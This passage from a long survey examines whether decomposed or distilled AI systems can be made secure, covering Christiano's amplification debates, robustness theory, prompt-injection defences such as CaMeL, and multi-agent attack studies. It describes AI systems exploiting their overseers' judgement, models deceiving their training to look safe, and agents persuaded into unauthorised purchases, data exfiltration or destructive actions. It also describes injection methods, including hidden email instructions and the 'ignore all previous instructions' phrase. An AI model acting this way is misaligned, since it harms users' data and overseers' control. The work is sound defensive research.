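Step 3 is meant to turn an average-case guarantee into a worst-case one. If Amplify(A) fails in 10% of its searches, it doesn't follow that the student is dangerous on 10% of inputs. Christiano stressed that the step relies only on Amplify(A)'s average performance.

Wei Dai objected that this depends on what the average covers. Amplify(A) might be able to find the bad inputs of every student it could have to examine except the one that training actually produces. Its average would then be excellent, but the induction would fail. Christiano replied that he would have Amplify(A) check the current student repeatedly during training, so that these checks made up about half of its tasks. A system that kept failing them could not have a good average.

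Wei Dai then asked what happens if most, but not all, of the students that appear during training are safe. If there are more than 100 of them, one could still be dangerous even with a 99% success rate. Christiano would take a student that seems fine, stop training it, and test it for much longer. He also expected to need several copies working together anyway, because a single model may misbehave by chance.

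Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about the mathematics of "on average". Christiano relies on online learning, a branch of learning theory that bounds a learner's regret, which is the total amount by which it falls short of the best model in some comparison class over a sequence of tasks. If the bound were the square root of the number of tasks, a learner could fall short on at most 1,000 tasks out of a million, or 0.1%, but all 1,000 could come in a row. Wei Dai pointed out that a learner whose bound still allowed 1,000 mistakes could get the next 1,000 questions wrong, so a few repeated tests prove little. Christiano answered that 1,001 repetitions would settle it and would add little to training.

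That answer works only while training continues. Wei Dai noted that the remaining mistakes may occur after deployment, when the system receives new kinds of input and people may be too slow to correct it. Christiano agreed and added that this is true of any machine learning system. This problem is worse for security than for ordinary performance because an attacker can choose when the system receives a new kind of input.

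Christiano's replies deal better with flaws that a search misses by chance than with flaws that no copy of A can recognise. If each search independently has a 10% chance of missing a flaw, five searches in a row will all miss it only once in 100,000 times. But if no copy of A can recognise that kind of flaw, a thousand searches will miss it too, and the result will look the same as it would for a safe student. Retraining then removes only the flaws that the search can find.

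For this reason Christiano requires that the search break down into subtasks that A can learn to do well. He conceded that simply asking Amplify(A) to find a bad input won't work, and he called finding a version that works an important research goal. If Amplify(A) can't do this job in any form, he wrote, "we are just screwed anyway". The induction therefore depends on whether the teacher can check that the student is secure, which is still an open question.

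### Imitation and reinforcement learning

So far the student has learned by imitating recorded answers, but distillation can also use reinforcement learning. In that case, the student produces its own answers, the amplified system scores them as its overseer, and training makes high-scoring answers more common.

Reinforcement learning adds a danger that imitation largely avoids, because even without an outside attacker, training searches for answers that score well, including those that do so only because they fool the overseer. If the overseer wildly overrates one answer in a million, training that tries ten million answers will find and reinforce about ten of the overrated ones. Christiano warned in 2016 that a system under strong pressure to win human approval would probably end up exploiting the cases where human judgement is unreasonable.

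In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. A developer can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as sending hidden signals by manipulating the computer's memory. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. Yudkowsky thought imitation was the most interesting part of Christiano's plan because an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and so would avoid this problem.

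But the imitation won't be exact, and Yudkowsky argues that its safety then depends on the kind of error. If the student were known to behave just like Christiano with an IQ five points lower, he would still consider it fairly safe. If its outputs were merely close to the original's by some measure of distance, he expects the guarantee to disappear "pretty damn fast against smart adversarial perturbations". And if people merely couldn't tell the two apart, there would be no protection against harms that people can't detect. A student that matches its teacher on nearly all recorded mail has at best one of these weaker kinds of closeness.

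Exact imitation is also difficult. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because that requires all of the calculator's abilities in addition to the person's own. A student has the same difficulty imitating a teacher that uses thousands of calls. Christiano replied that he found perfect imitation implausible and that his approach doesn't rely on it. He would use a smarter overseer with some insight into the student's reasoning, together with techniques for improving worst-case behaviour. He considered both to be hard problems.

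One way to combine the two methods, which Christiano mentioned, is to keep a student that learns by reinforcement close to one that learned by imitation. A version of this called quantilizing picks at random from the best-scoring answers that the imitator might give. If it picks from the top 1%, no answer can become more than 100 times as likely as it was for the imitator, so the probability of a disastrous answer can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000. This limits both the damage and the benefit of searching for high-scoring answers.

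Christiano called such measures tricky and thought the overseer's own vulnerabilities had to be removed anyway, because a competitive AI must be able to search through many possible actions for the one it rates highest. Wei Dai thought an overseer could conduct that search more safely than training could, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many options to consider and which to avoid, while reinforcement learning applies the same crude search everywhere. Christiano mostly hoped that security amplification would make the overseer hard enough to fool. Wei Dai still worried that meta-execution resembles programming, where people make mistakes in breaking a task down, and that reinforcement learning from such an overseer would push the student to find those mistakes.

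How much the choice of method matters depends on the task. A search can exploit a great deal if the email student writes whole replies and the overseer judges how helpful they seem, but little if the student can output only a date and the overseer gives full marks only for the date the teacher would choose.

### Adversarial training, verification and transparency

In 2018 Christiano described three techniques for improving a model's worst-case behaviour. He wrote that the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with current methods might turn out to be impossible. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. A student that finds and forwards bank statements because of an email fails in roughly this way, while one that answers "none" because of a footer has only made a mistake.

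*Adversarial training* uses another system to search for inputs on which the student fails catastrophically, then trains the student on those inputs. Christiano himself objects that some failures will always be too hard to find. He supposes that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year-long search would then reach the 24th, and an attacker with a thousand times the resources would find about ten more, none of which the student has trained on. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, added that the defender has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. He thought that adversarial training might meet this standard, but that it would be very hard to know when it had.

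A later variant does not need an actual bad input. In Hubinger's version, the student trains both to imitate the amplified system and to lower that system's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also considers models that learn to deceive their training process and look safe only during training. The method therefore depends on the estimate being accurate. Hubinger points out that the student may become stronger than the systems it learned from, by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and that even a weaker student might hide its flaws from the overseer.

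*Verification* means searching for a proof that no input makes the system misbehave. The proof needs an exact definition of misbehaviour, which at first looked to Christiano like an unfixable obstacle. One of his answers is to define misbehaviour using a slow, trusted model of the overseer, so that verification could "distill a very slow reliable model into a fast reliable model". That would solve the problem of insecure students. Each verified student could help build a trusted model for the next round, so only the first round would need some other basis for trust, perhaps a restriction to a narrow range of questions.

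Shah thought the lack of a definition ruled out most uses of verification, but accepted that verification might in theory pass a guarantee from one model to another. He objected to the amount of computation this would take. Most techniques assume unlimited fast access to the definition, and here each consultation means running a slow model. He also thought that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more consultations than training does, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano doubted that this was always true, because verification may add little computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard. "Never forward a bank statement" might be an easy property, since a model that does nothing satisfies it, but "Always do what the teacher would do" is not.

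*Transparency* means looking inside the model to see how it reaches its answers. Christiano argued that this should work better for malign failures than for mistakes. A part of the model that does nothing useful during training can't have become intelligent, so a malign failure has to use machinery that also runs on ordinary training data, where researchers can study it. Prompt injection seems to fit this description, because the student learned to follow users' instructions and an attack uses the same ability to make it follow instructions in text it shouldn't obey.

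Shah agreed that transparency would add safety but did not see how it could guarantee it, because no one can be sure that transparency tools reveal every way a model might fail. Christiano worried that repeatedly training a model on the failures these tools reveal might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He advised anyone who found a potential catastrophe with these tools to treat it as a near miss and rethink the project.

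The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now works on estimating the probability of catastrophic failure from a model's internal parameters, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. One of its researchers, writing in a personal capacity, describes the approach as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. On this view, 100 good answers to random questions don't justify a claim about the model's average answer. Averaged over simple neural networks with random parameters, an algorithm from the group estimates a network's average output with less computation than sampling does.

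However, trained networks are far from random, so the estimator needs extra information about their structure. The same researcher writes that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. There may also be a basic limit on what inspection can reveal. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a finished model could be that opaque, inspecting it would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch the structure form during training. This is at least possible for a company that distils its own student, but not for a customer who receives only the finished model.

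### Whether a robust fast model exists, and whether training can find it

Theorists have studied both questions for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier is robust at an input if it still gives the right answer after any change to that input of size at most ε. Its robust error is the probability that it is not robust at a random input.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier. Perhaps no robust classifier exists. Perhaps finding one takes too much data, or too much computation. Or perhaps nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet. They argue against a shortage of data. If one of N candidate classifiers has a robust error of at most δ, then roughly

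((δ + δ′) / δ′²) × log N

examples are enough to find one with a robust error of at most δ + δ′. With δ and δ′ both at 1% and a million candidates, that is about 2,800 examples, leaving aside constant factors, and a trillion candidates need only twice as many. The drawback is that the procedure compares the candidates on every small change to every example, which may take exponential time.

Their main theorem shows that a broad family of learning methods sometimes can't avoid this extra computation. They construct a task that is easy to learn when robustness isn't required, and for which a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier. Yet no efficient method in the family can find one, even if it only has to withstand very small changes to its input. The family consists of statistical query algorithms, which work from averages over the data rather than individual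 examples. It includes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The task is artificial, with two groups of points hidden in what otherwise looks like random noise, so the theorem doesn't show that reading email is a task of this kind.

Distillation also gives the trainer a secure teacher that will answer questions about any input, including hostile emails. The learner in this theorem has no such teacher, so the theorem doesn't rule out a secure student. It does show that even a large amount of ordinary data can be insufficient, which is an argument for asking the teacher about hostile inputs.

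*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) strengthens the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues by requiring the robust classifier to be efficient as well. Under cryptographic assumptions, it gives a task on strings of bits for which some efficient classifier tolerates a small fixed number of changed bits, but learning any classifier with non-trivial robustness is computationally infeasible. So even where an efficient, robust model exists, training may be unable to find it.

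In these theorems, a classifier is fragile if any bad input exists, whereas Christiano asks how hard bad inputs are to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs classifiers that attackers with limited computing power can rarely fool, although attackers with unlimited power can fool them far more often. It also proves that non-trivial protection of this kind requires computational problems that are hard on average. A teacher could therefore be secure in Christiano's sense even if bad inputs exist. But there is no obvious reason why a student trained only on such a teacher's answers would reproduce the hard problem that protects the teacher.

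The other line of theory concerns size, which matters here because developers often distil a large model into a smaller one. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. A small constant means that small changes to the input have small effects. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that learns from n examples with d-dimensional inputs. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least about

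(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. Here σ² is the noise level and ε is now the amount by which the model's error falls below it.

The proof assumes that the inputs are isoperimetric, meaning that any smooth function has nearly the same value on most of them. The probability that a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension. Among N such functions, the probability that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters of moderate size behaves like a collection in which log N is about p, so a good fit is unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p. With 60,000 examples and 100 dimensions, the lower bound on L is about 1 for a model with six million parameters and about 10 for one with 60,000.

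Bubeck and Sellke apply this to distillation and conclude that training a large network and then distilling it into a small one does not avoid the law. If the small network keeps s of the large network's p parameters, the bound depends on s multiplied by a logarithm that contains p. Making the original network a thousand times larger adds only about 7 to that logarithm, so the small network gains almost nothing from it.

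Whether the law applies to a secured assistant's student depends on whether the student fits noise. If the teacher has memorised noisy labels and the student copies its answers to the same examples, the student fits the noise too, and the bound holds. But if the teacher's answers follow a smooth rule, the student can learn that rule without fitting any noise. Bubeck and Sellke say that their theorem needs noise because a smooth and perfectly accurate model might exist without it. They also note that the bound doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. The law therefore gives reason to worry about small students that fit their teachers' noise, but it doesn't show that small students in general must be fragile.

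Later work has weakened the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a bound of order √(n/p) for any data within a bounded region, which drops the isoperimetry assumption but loses the factor of d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists an extension by Das and colleagues from squared error to the losses commonly used to train classifiers. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, obtains the original rate for examples that depend on one another in a chain, provided the label noise is independent given the inputs. This is somewhat closer to a company's stored mail, where a message is often a reply to the previous one. The paper also describes an extension to pruned networks by Kumar, Luo and Sellke, in which a network's effective size includes the information about the data contained in the choice of which connections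 to keep.

All these laws give lower bounds, so a student that is large enough may still be fragile. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of network stays non-robust however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust at about the size the law predicts. The laws also measure changes to an input by distance. That suits image classifiers, which attackers can fool with tiny changes to the pixels. But a hidden paragraph changes an email a lot, and the student should ignore it because of who wrote it, while a Lipschitz constant doesn't take authorship into account.

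## Attacks on agent systems built from separate parts

Developers who build assistants on language models face a version of Christiano's problem, because an assistant reads emails and web pages that anybody could have written and can also send messages, move money or delete files. Some developers divide the assistant into parts and keep untrusted text away from the part that chooses actions. Others build teams of specialised agents that write to one another freely. Both designs split the work into steps, so attacks on them can show whether splitting is enough to improve security or whether the gain depends on how the parts communicate.

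### One model acts and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Simon Willison, 2023) proposes building an assistant from two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and may use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that it could turn hostile at any moment. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

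Suppose the user requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, and the controller inserts the email into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model sends a command to display VAR2. The user reads the summary, but the privileged model, which controls the tools, receives only the variable names in place of the email and its summary. These names work like the pointers in meta-execution, except that the privileged model can't open them.

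Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them before showing it to the privileged model. The date in the email assistant is an answer of this kind. Anything longer could contain the attack, so he warns developers never to feed one model's free text into another that has tools.

He also called his solution "pretty bad". It is harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that leaks text to the privileged model undoes the protection. A hostile email can still make the summary tell the user to paste a block of scrambled private data into the attacker's website. He thought asking the user to approve every action was no better, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

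The design also lets an injection change the data that the plan uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in Dana's last email. The privileged model plans the right steps, but a hidden instruction makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the controller sends the contract there. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, states that when the plan is fixed, an injection can't add a tool call, but it can corrupt an answer that the plan then uses. In one of its examples, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends.

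### How CaMeL controls the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind closed much of this gap with a system called CaMeL, which keeps the two models and adds rules about where each piece of data may go. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes roughly the following process.

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program fixes which tools will run, in what order and under what conditions.
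2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It makes the tool calls itself and sends untrusted text to the quarantined model when the program asks for that.
3. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values went into making each new one.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

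In the contract example, the tag might list the user and Dana as permitted readers. The hidden instruction still fools the quarantined model, and the program still tries to send the contract to the attacker. But the policy checks the recipient against the list of readers and blocks the transfer. No language model takes part in that decision, so the attacker can't change it by fooling a model.

The protection depends on the tags, which follow data into the arguments of a call but not into the choice between calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that takes one path if the quarantined model answers 1 and another if it doesn't. An injection can make the model answer 1 exactly when the private notes contain a 1, so an observer who sees which path the plan took learns whether they do. Each such choice reveals one bit. If a plan made 20 of them, an observer could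 pick out one value from about a million.

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare. In all six, it must be impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action once an agent has taken it in. The strictest design lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. This works for a customer-service bot that only has to send links, but not for tasks that depend on a document's contents. Another design fixes the sequence of actions in advance. If the user asks the agent to send today's schedule to the boss, a malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change the whole message. A program like CaMeL's has the same weakness wherever no policy forbids the change.

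Another of the six designs defends against a hostile user. Someone who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote may add instructions to grant a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the user's words before a model writes the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. Each of their designs gains security by preventing the agent from doing some tasks.

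### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

AgentDojo, a standard test for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team chat. It tests 35 attacker goals by planting instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of these attacks with comparable task performance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They adapted the test for teams of agents by dividing the tools among two to four specialists under an orchestrator, which takes the user's request and delegates parts of it. They tested each of five models against 949 attacks in each of three arrangements: without CaMeL, with a separate CaMeL in every agent, and with a version that also covers the messages between agents. The table gives the share of attacks that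 succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The attacks are static, which limits what we can conclude from these numbers. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking that as immunity, since large-scale adaptive tests have broken every frontier model tried. Flash Lite's low attack rate is probably due partly to incompetence, as it completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks. The better argument for CaMeL is its design. The planner doesn't read the planted text, so a low attack rate here depends less on which attacks the testers chose.

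Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. An ordinary agent can look at what a tool returns before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL's planner has to write code for a result it hasn't seen, and the researchers had to document every tool's output format before it could do this reasonably well. "Comparable task performance" therefore overstates how well CaMeL does on tasks like these. Extending the protection to messages between agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

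### When one agent's data becomes another agent's instructions

About nine of the 4,745 attacks (0.2%) got past the individually protected agents. All of them used the same route, which Peters-Gill and colleagues also demonstrated in a separate experiment with GPT-5.2. A user asks an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's planner reads the records, so both plans stay the same.

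The orchestrator's program then pastes the summary into a request to a third agent, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack". The third agent treats the resulting text as the user's request, so its planner reads all of it, including the attacker's instruction, and adds an email to its program. That email sends the applicants' data to a stranger, even though each agent has followed its own rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Their result covers any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and the agents can call any of their tools and pass on the result. In any such hierarchy, some user request will lead one agent to build another's instructions out of untrusted data, so securing each agent separately is not enough.

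The remedy gives each call between agents two channels. One carries an instruction in plain language, which the interpreter rejects if any part depends on a tool's output. The other carries named values whose contents the receiving planner can't read. With both channels, none of the attacks succeeded. For a single model, zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% on attacks of this type. The experiments ran without data policies, so they tested whether an attacker could change the plan but not whether the attacker could corrupt an answer.

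This result matters for meta-execution, which depends on the copies not sending one another harmful messages. In the job-applicant experiment, a benign program passed on a harmful message because its task did not include checking for one.

### Teams that pass free text

Many agent systems have no such channels. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator assigns the work, and the other five retrieve filings, run calculations, analyse the results, check them against regulations and write the output. At first the only protection was a set of rules in each agent's prompt. They defined 14 attack routes and wrote 50 attack texts for each, reworking those that failed early on until they got past the rules. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role.

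The tests covered three models from 2024, and the figure reported for each route is its highest success rate. The most effective route was a poisoned document, which worked 48% of the time. The table groups the routes by where the attack enters.

| Entry point | Routes | Rules in prompts only | With four added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Output of tools | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
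| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after. The second figure doesn't match the rates for their individual categories, which average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of routes, but the drop is large either way.

The first defence signs every message cryptographically and records its origin. The second checks the format and length of everything that crosses an agent's boundary and runs a classifier to detect instructions. The third gives each agent access only to the tools its role requires, and a gateway outside the models enforces this. The fourth monitors traffic for unusual patterns, such as a message to an unexpected recipient. Signing alone cut the success rate of attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, and the boundary checks cut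 that of attacks through tools from 43% to 9.5%. Restricting the tools stopped every observed attempt by an agent to exceed its privileges, but attacks through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, presumably because an attacker can do a lot of harm with the tools an agent's role allows.

These numbers probably overstate how well the defences work, because Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the rules in the prompts and then kept them fixed, without adapting them to get around the signatures or the classifier. A signature also proves only which agent sent a message, so a retrieval agent taken over by a poisoned document will still sign the attacker's instructions. The study shows that dividing the work among six agents, separated only by their prompts, left the team easy to exploit. It has no single-agent version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether six agents were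 easier or harder to attack than one.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. It uses a simulated kitchen where GPT-4o-mini controls robots that put food away. The attacker leaves a notice claiming that a mug and an egg are contaminated and must be broken at once. The researchers added this text to what a robot observes and measured the share of the two objects that got broken.

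With a single robot, the average was 70%. With two robots, Alice and Bob, it was 80% when only Alice saw the notice and 100% when both did. The second robot brought no protection because one call to the model processed both robots' observations and chose both actions. Bob joined in the breaking in all five runs in which only Alice saw the notice, but Alice never joined in when only Bob saw it. The researchers attribute this difference to Alice's part coming first in the prompt, which means the model has already chosen her action before it reaches Bob's observations.

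Nagaraja and colleagues then gave each robot its own call, which contained only that robot's observations. In a new set of runs, Bob took part in three out of five with the shared call and in none with separate calls. Alice still obeyed the notice in front of her, so the share of objects the team broke fell only from 90% to 50%. With so few runs, all three of Bob's lapses would fall among the shared-call runs by chance about one time in twelve, even if the two arrangements were equally vulnerable. However, a test with three robots gave the same result. With separate calls, neither of Alice's teammates broke anything in five runs.

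The separation was also incomplete, because the robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. The researchers tried 11 new versions of the notice, once each, without getting Bob to break anything. The twelfth said the egg was leaking salmonella onto the food Bob was carrying. This claim entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasons in four. In one run, Bob broke the egg after finishing his own job. The attack had reached him through the shared memory. In some earlier runs, the list of subtasks had also carried orders such as "break the mug" into his prompt, but he ignored them.

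Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, studied what happens once an attacker controls one agent. They built five teams of agents, for travel planning, personal assistance, financial journalism, programming and debate, and collected 238 harmful actions, such as buying something without permission or deleting the user's files. They secretly instructed one agent to keep playing its role while persuading the others to carry out a particular action. They repeated this with each agent in turn, excluded cases where the compromised agent could carry out the action itself, and counted an action as achieved if the attack succeeded with at least one choice of compromised agent.

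The success rate ranged from 40% to 82% across eight models. Larger models often did worse. For example, the rate was 68% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 82% for one with 70 billion. Ending the user's request with an order to ignore all previous instructions was usually less effective, with success rates of 36% to 64%. So an agent that can converse is a better attacker than a fixed text, which is a problem for any system whose safety depends on one compromised part being unable to persuade the rest. Nöther and colleagues also added an agent that reads all messages and stops the run if it suspects that another agent is compromised. This cut the success rate by 63% for one model but by only 27% for GPT-4.1, where more than half of the harmful actions still succeeded.

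### Committees of different models

Limiting what passes between agents doesn't help if the attacker only wants a wrong answer. CaMeL can stop a fooled reader from sending a contract to a stranger, but it doesn't make the reader harder to fool. Many companies and researchers use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and an attacker who wants a different grade only has to fool the judge.

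Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked such judges with a program that evolves hostile text. It starts with 50 candidates, keeps and alters the more successful ones over 20 generations, and can query the model up to 1,000 times. Maloyan counted an attack as successful if it reversed a comparison between two answers or moved a score by at least two points. Attacks on the weakest judge, Gemma-3-4B, succeeded in 73.8% of cases. Using committees of models from different families, which decided by majority vote, lowered this rate to 39.4% with three members, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven.

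Voting among copies of Gemma would not have produced this improvement. The judges ran without randomness, so identical copies would all give the same verdict and the rate would stay at 73.8%. Even if the copies failed independently, a committee of five would fail 88% of the time, because voting raises the failure rate when each voter is usually wrong. Maloyan notes that the jury theorem therefore can't explain the improvement, and suggests that different models make different mistakes. An attack tuned to one open model worked on another only 50% to 63% of the time.

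Part of the gain may come from diluting the weakest judge with better ones. But attacks still succeeded against the strongest single judge, Claude 3 Opus, 42.9% of the time, so replacing Gemma with a better model can't account for the whole improvement. Independent errors can't either, because seven judges that each failed independently in 45% of cases would return the wrong majority verdict 39% of the time, twice the rate Maloyan measured. Most likely, the attacks were tuned to individual models and worked less well against the others. If so, an attacker who tuned the text against the committee's joint verdict might regain much of the lost success rate. Maloyan also reports, from preliminary experiments and without figures, that committees of models from a single family gain much less.

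Unlike a system that splits the input, a committee gives every member the whole attack. It relies on the attacker failing to find one text that fools most members. A student trained on the committee's verdicts would be a single model, so an attacker would need to fool only that model, even if it reproduced every recorded verdict.

### The limit on messages matters more than the number of steps

CaMeL needs only two models, and its quarantined model may read an entire document at once. Paul and Nandy's system had six agents and those of Nöther and colleagues had several, yet attacks on them often succeeded. The number of steps therefore does little by itself to prevent attacks. In both the robot study and the team version of AgentDojo, the same agents became safer when the researchers blocked one path for untrusted text, and the attacks that still succeeded used a path that remained open.

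These experiments support a restricted form of Christiano's premise. A decomposed system can be much more secure than the model inside it if ordinary code enforces what may pass between the parts and the harm requires an action that the code can block. None of the studies tests the more ambitious claim that splitting a judgement into ever smaller pieces makes the judgement itself harder to corrupt. Meta-execution also relies on the copies to word their messages carefully, and in these experiments relying on a language model's care gave weaker protection than enforcing limits in code.

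Suppose a company trains a student on the transcripts of a CaMeL system, which record the requests, the programs, the values returned and the calls that the interpreter allowed or refused. The student can learn what a sensible program looks like and which calls are usually refused. It can't copy the separation itself, because the untrusted text is in its prompt, so refusals that the interpreter guaranteed now depend on what the student learned from examples.

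Putting the interpreter back around the student restores only part of the protection. CaMeL's tags are useful because each value depends on only a few sources. Any word a one-pass model reads can affect any word it writes, so the interpreter would have to tag each of the student's outputs as coming from everything in its prompt. A policy against sending mail to addresses derived from untrusted text would then block all mail whenever the student had read a single web page. Cruder rules would still work, such as a list of approved recipients or a gateway that denies the student certain tools.

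The company could instead distil the parts separately, training one small model to write the programs from the user's request alone and another to read the documents. This would preserve the boundary between them and the interpreter's guarantees. But every request would still need several calls, and the planner would still have to write programs without access to the data they process, a restriction that makes CaMeL much less useful.

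## Image classifiers: whether a student keeps its teacher's robustness

The longest-running research on whether a student can learn security from its teacher's examples uses image classifiers. Researchers can attack the teacher and student with the same program and count how often each fails. The attacker usually makes changes too small for a person to notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. Most of the experiments below use CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck.

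### Defensive distillation

Distillation was first used in this field as a defence. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network, then a second of the same size on the first one's outputs, hoping that the second would be harder to fool. The teacher was not itself protected against attack, so the experiment tested whether distillation can create robustness, not whether it preserves it.

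A classifier computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + …).

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value spreads the probability more evenly. A teacher might label a badly written 7 as 60% a seven and 40% a one, which gives the student more information than the label "seven" alone. Papernot and colleagues trained both networks at a high temperature, then ran the student at T = 1.

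Their attack calculated the gradient, or how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. It then altered the most promising pixels and repeated the process, changing at most 112 pixels. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary network. Against distilled networks, the rate was 91% at T = 1, 24.67% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at T = 100. Distillation changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel slightly.

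The defence worked by making the gradient vanish. With only two classes, the probability p of the right class depends on the gap d between the two logits, and its sensitivity to a pixel x is

∂p/∂x = (p(1 − p)/T) × ∂d/∂x.

Suppose training at T = 100 teaches the student to give the right class a probability of 99%. The gap is then 100 × ln 99, or about 460. When T returns to 1, the same gap gives the wrong class a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the factor p(1 − p) becomes just as small. The usual 32-bit number format can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack can't use it to choose how to change the image.

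Papernot and colleagues found that, with distillation at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for an ordinary network. They took this as a sign that the student had become less sensitive to its input, though they said the claim needed more formal analysis. But changing the temperature never changes which logit is largest. Any image that fools the student at T = 100 therefore still fools it at T = 1, and lowering the temperature only makes such an image harder to find.

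Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the logits and found that their average total size had risen from 5.8 to 482. They divided the logits by T before calculating the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack against distilled networks, which slightly favours the ordinary network in this comparison, but the results show no sign of a real defence.

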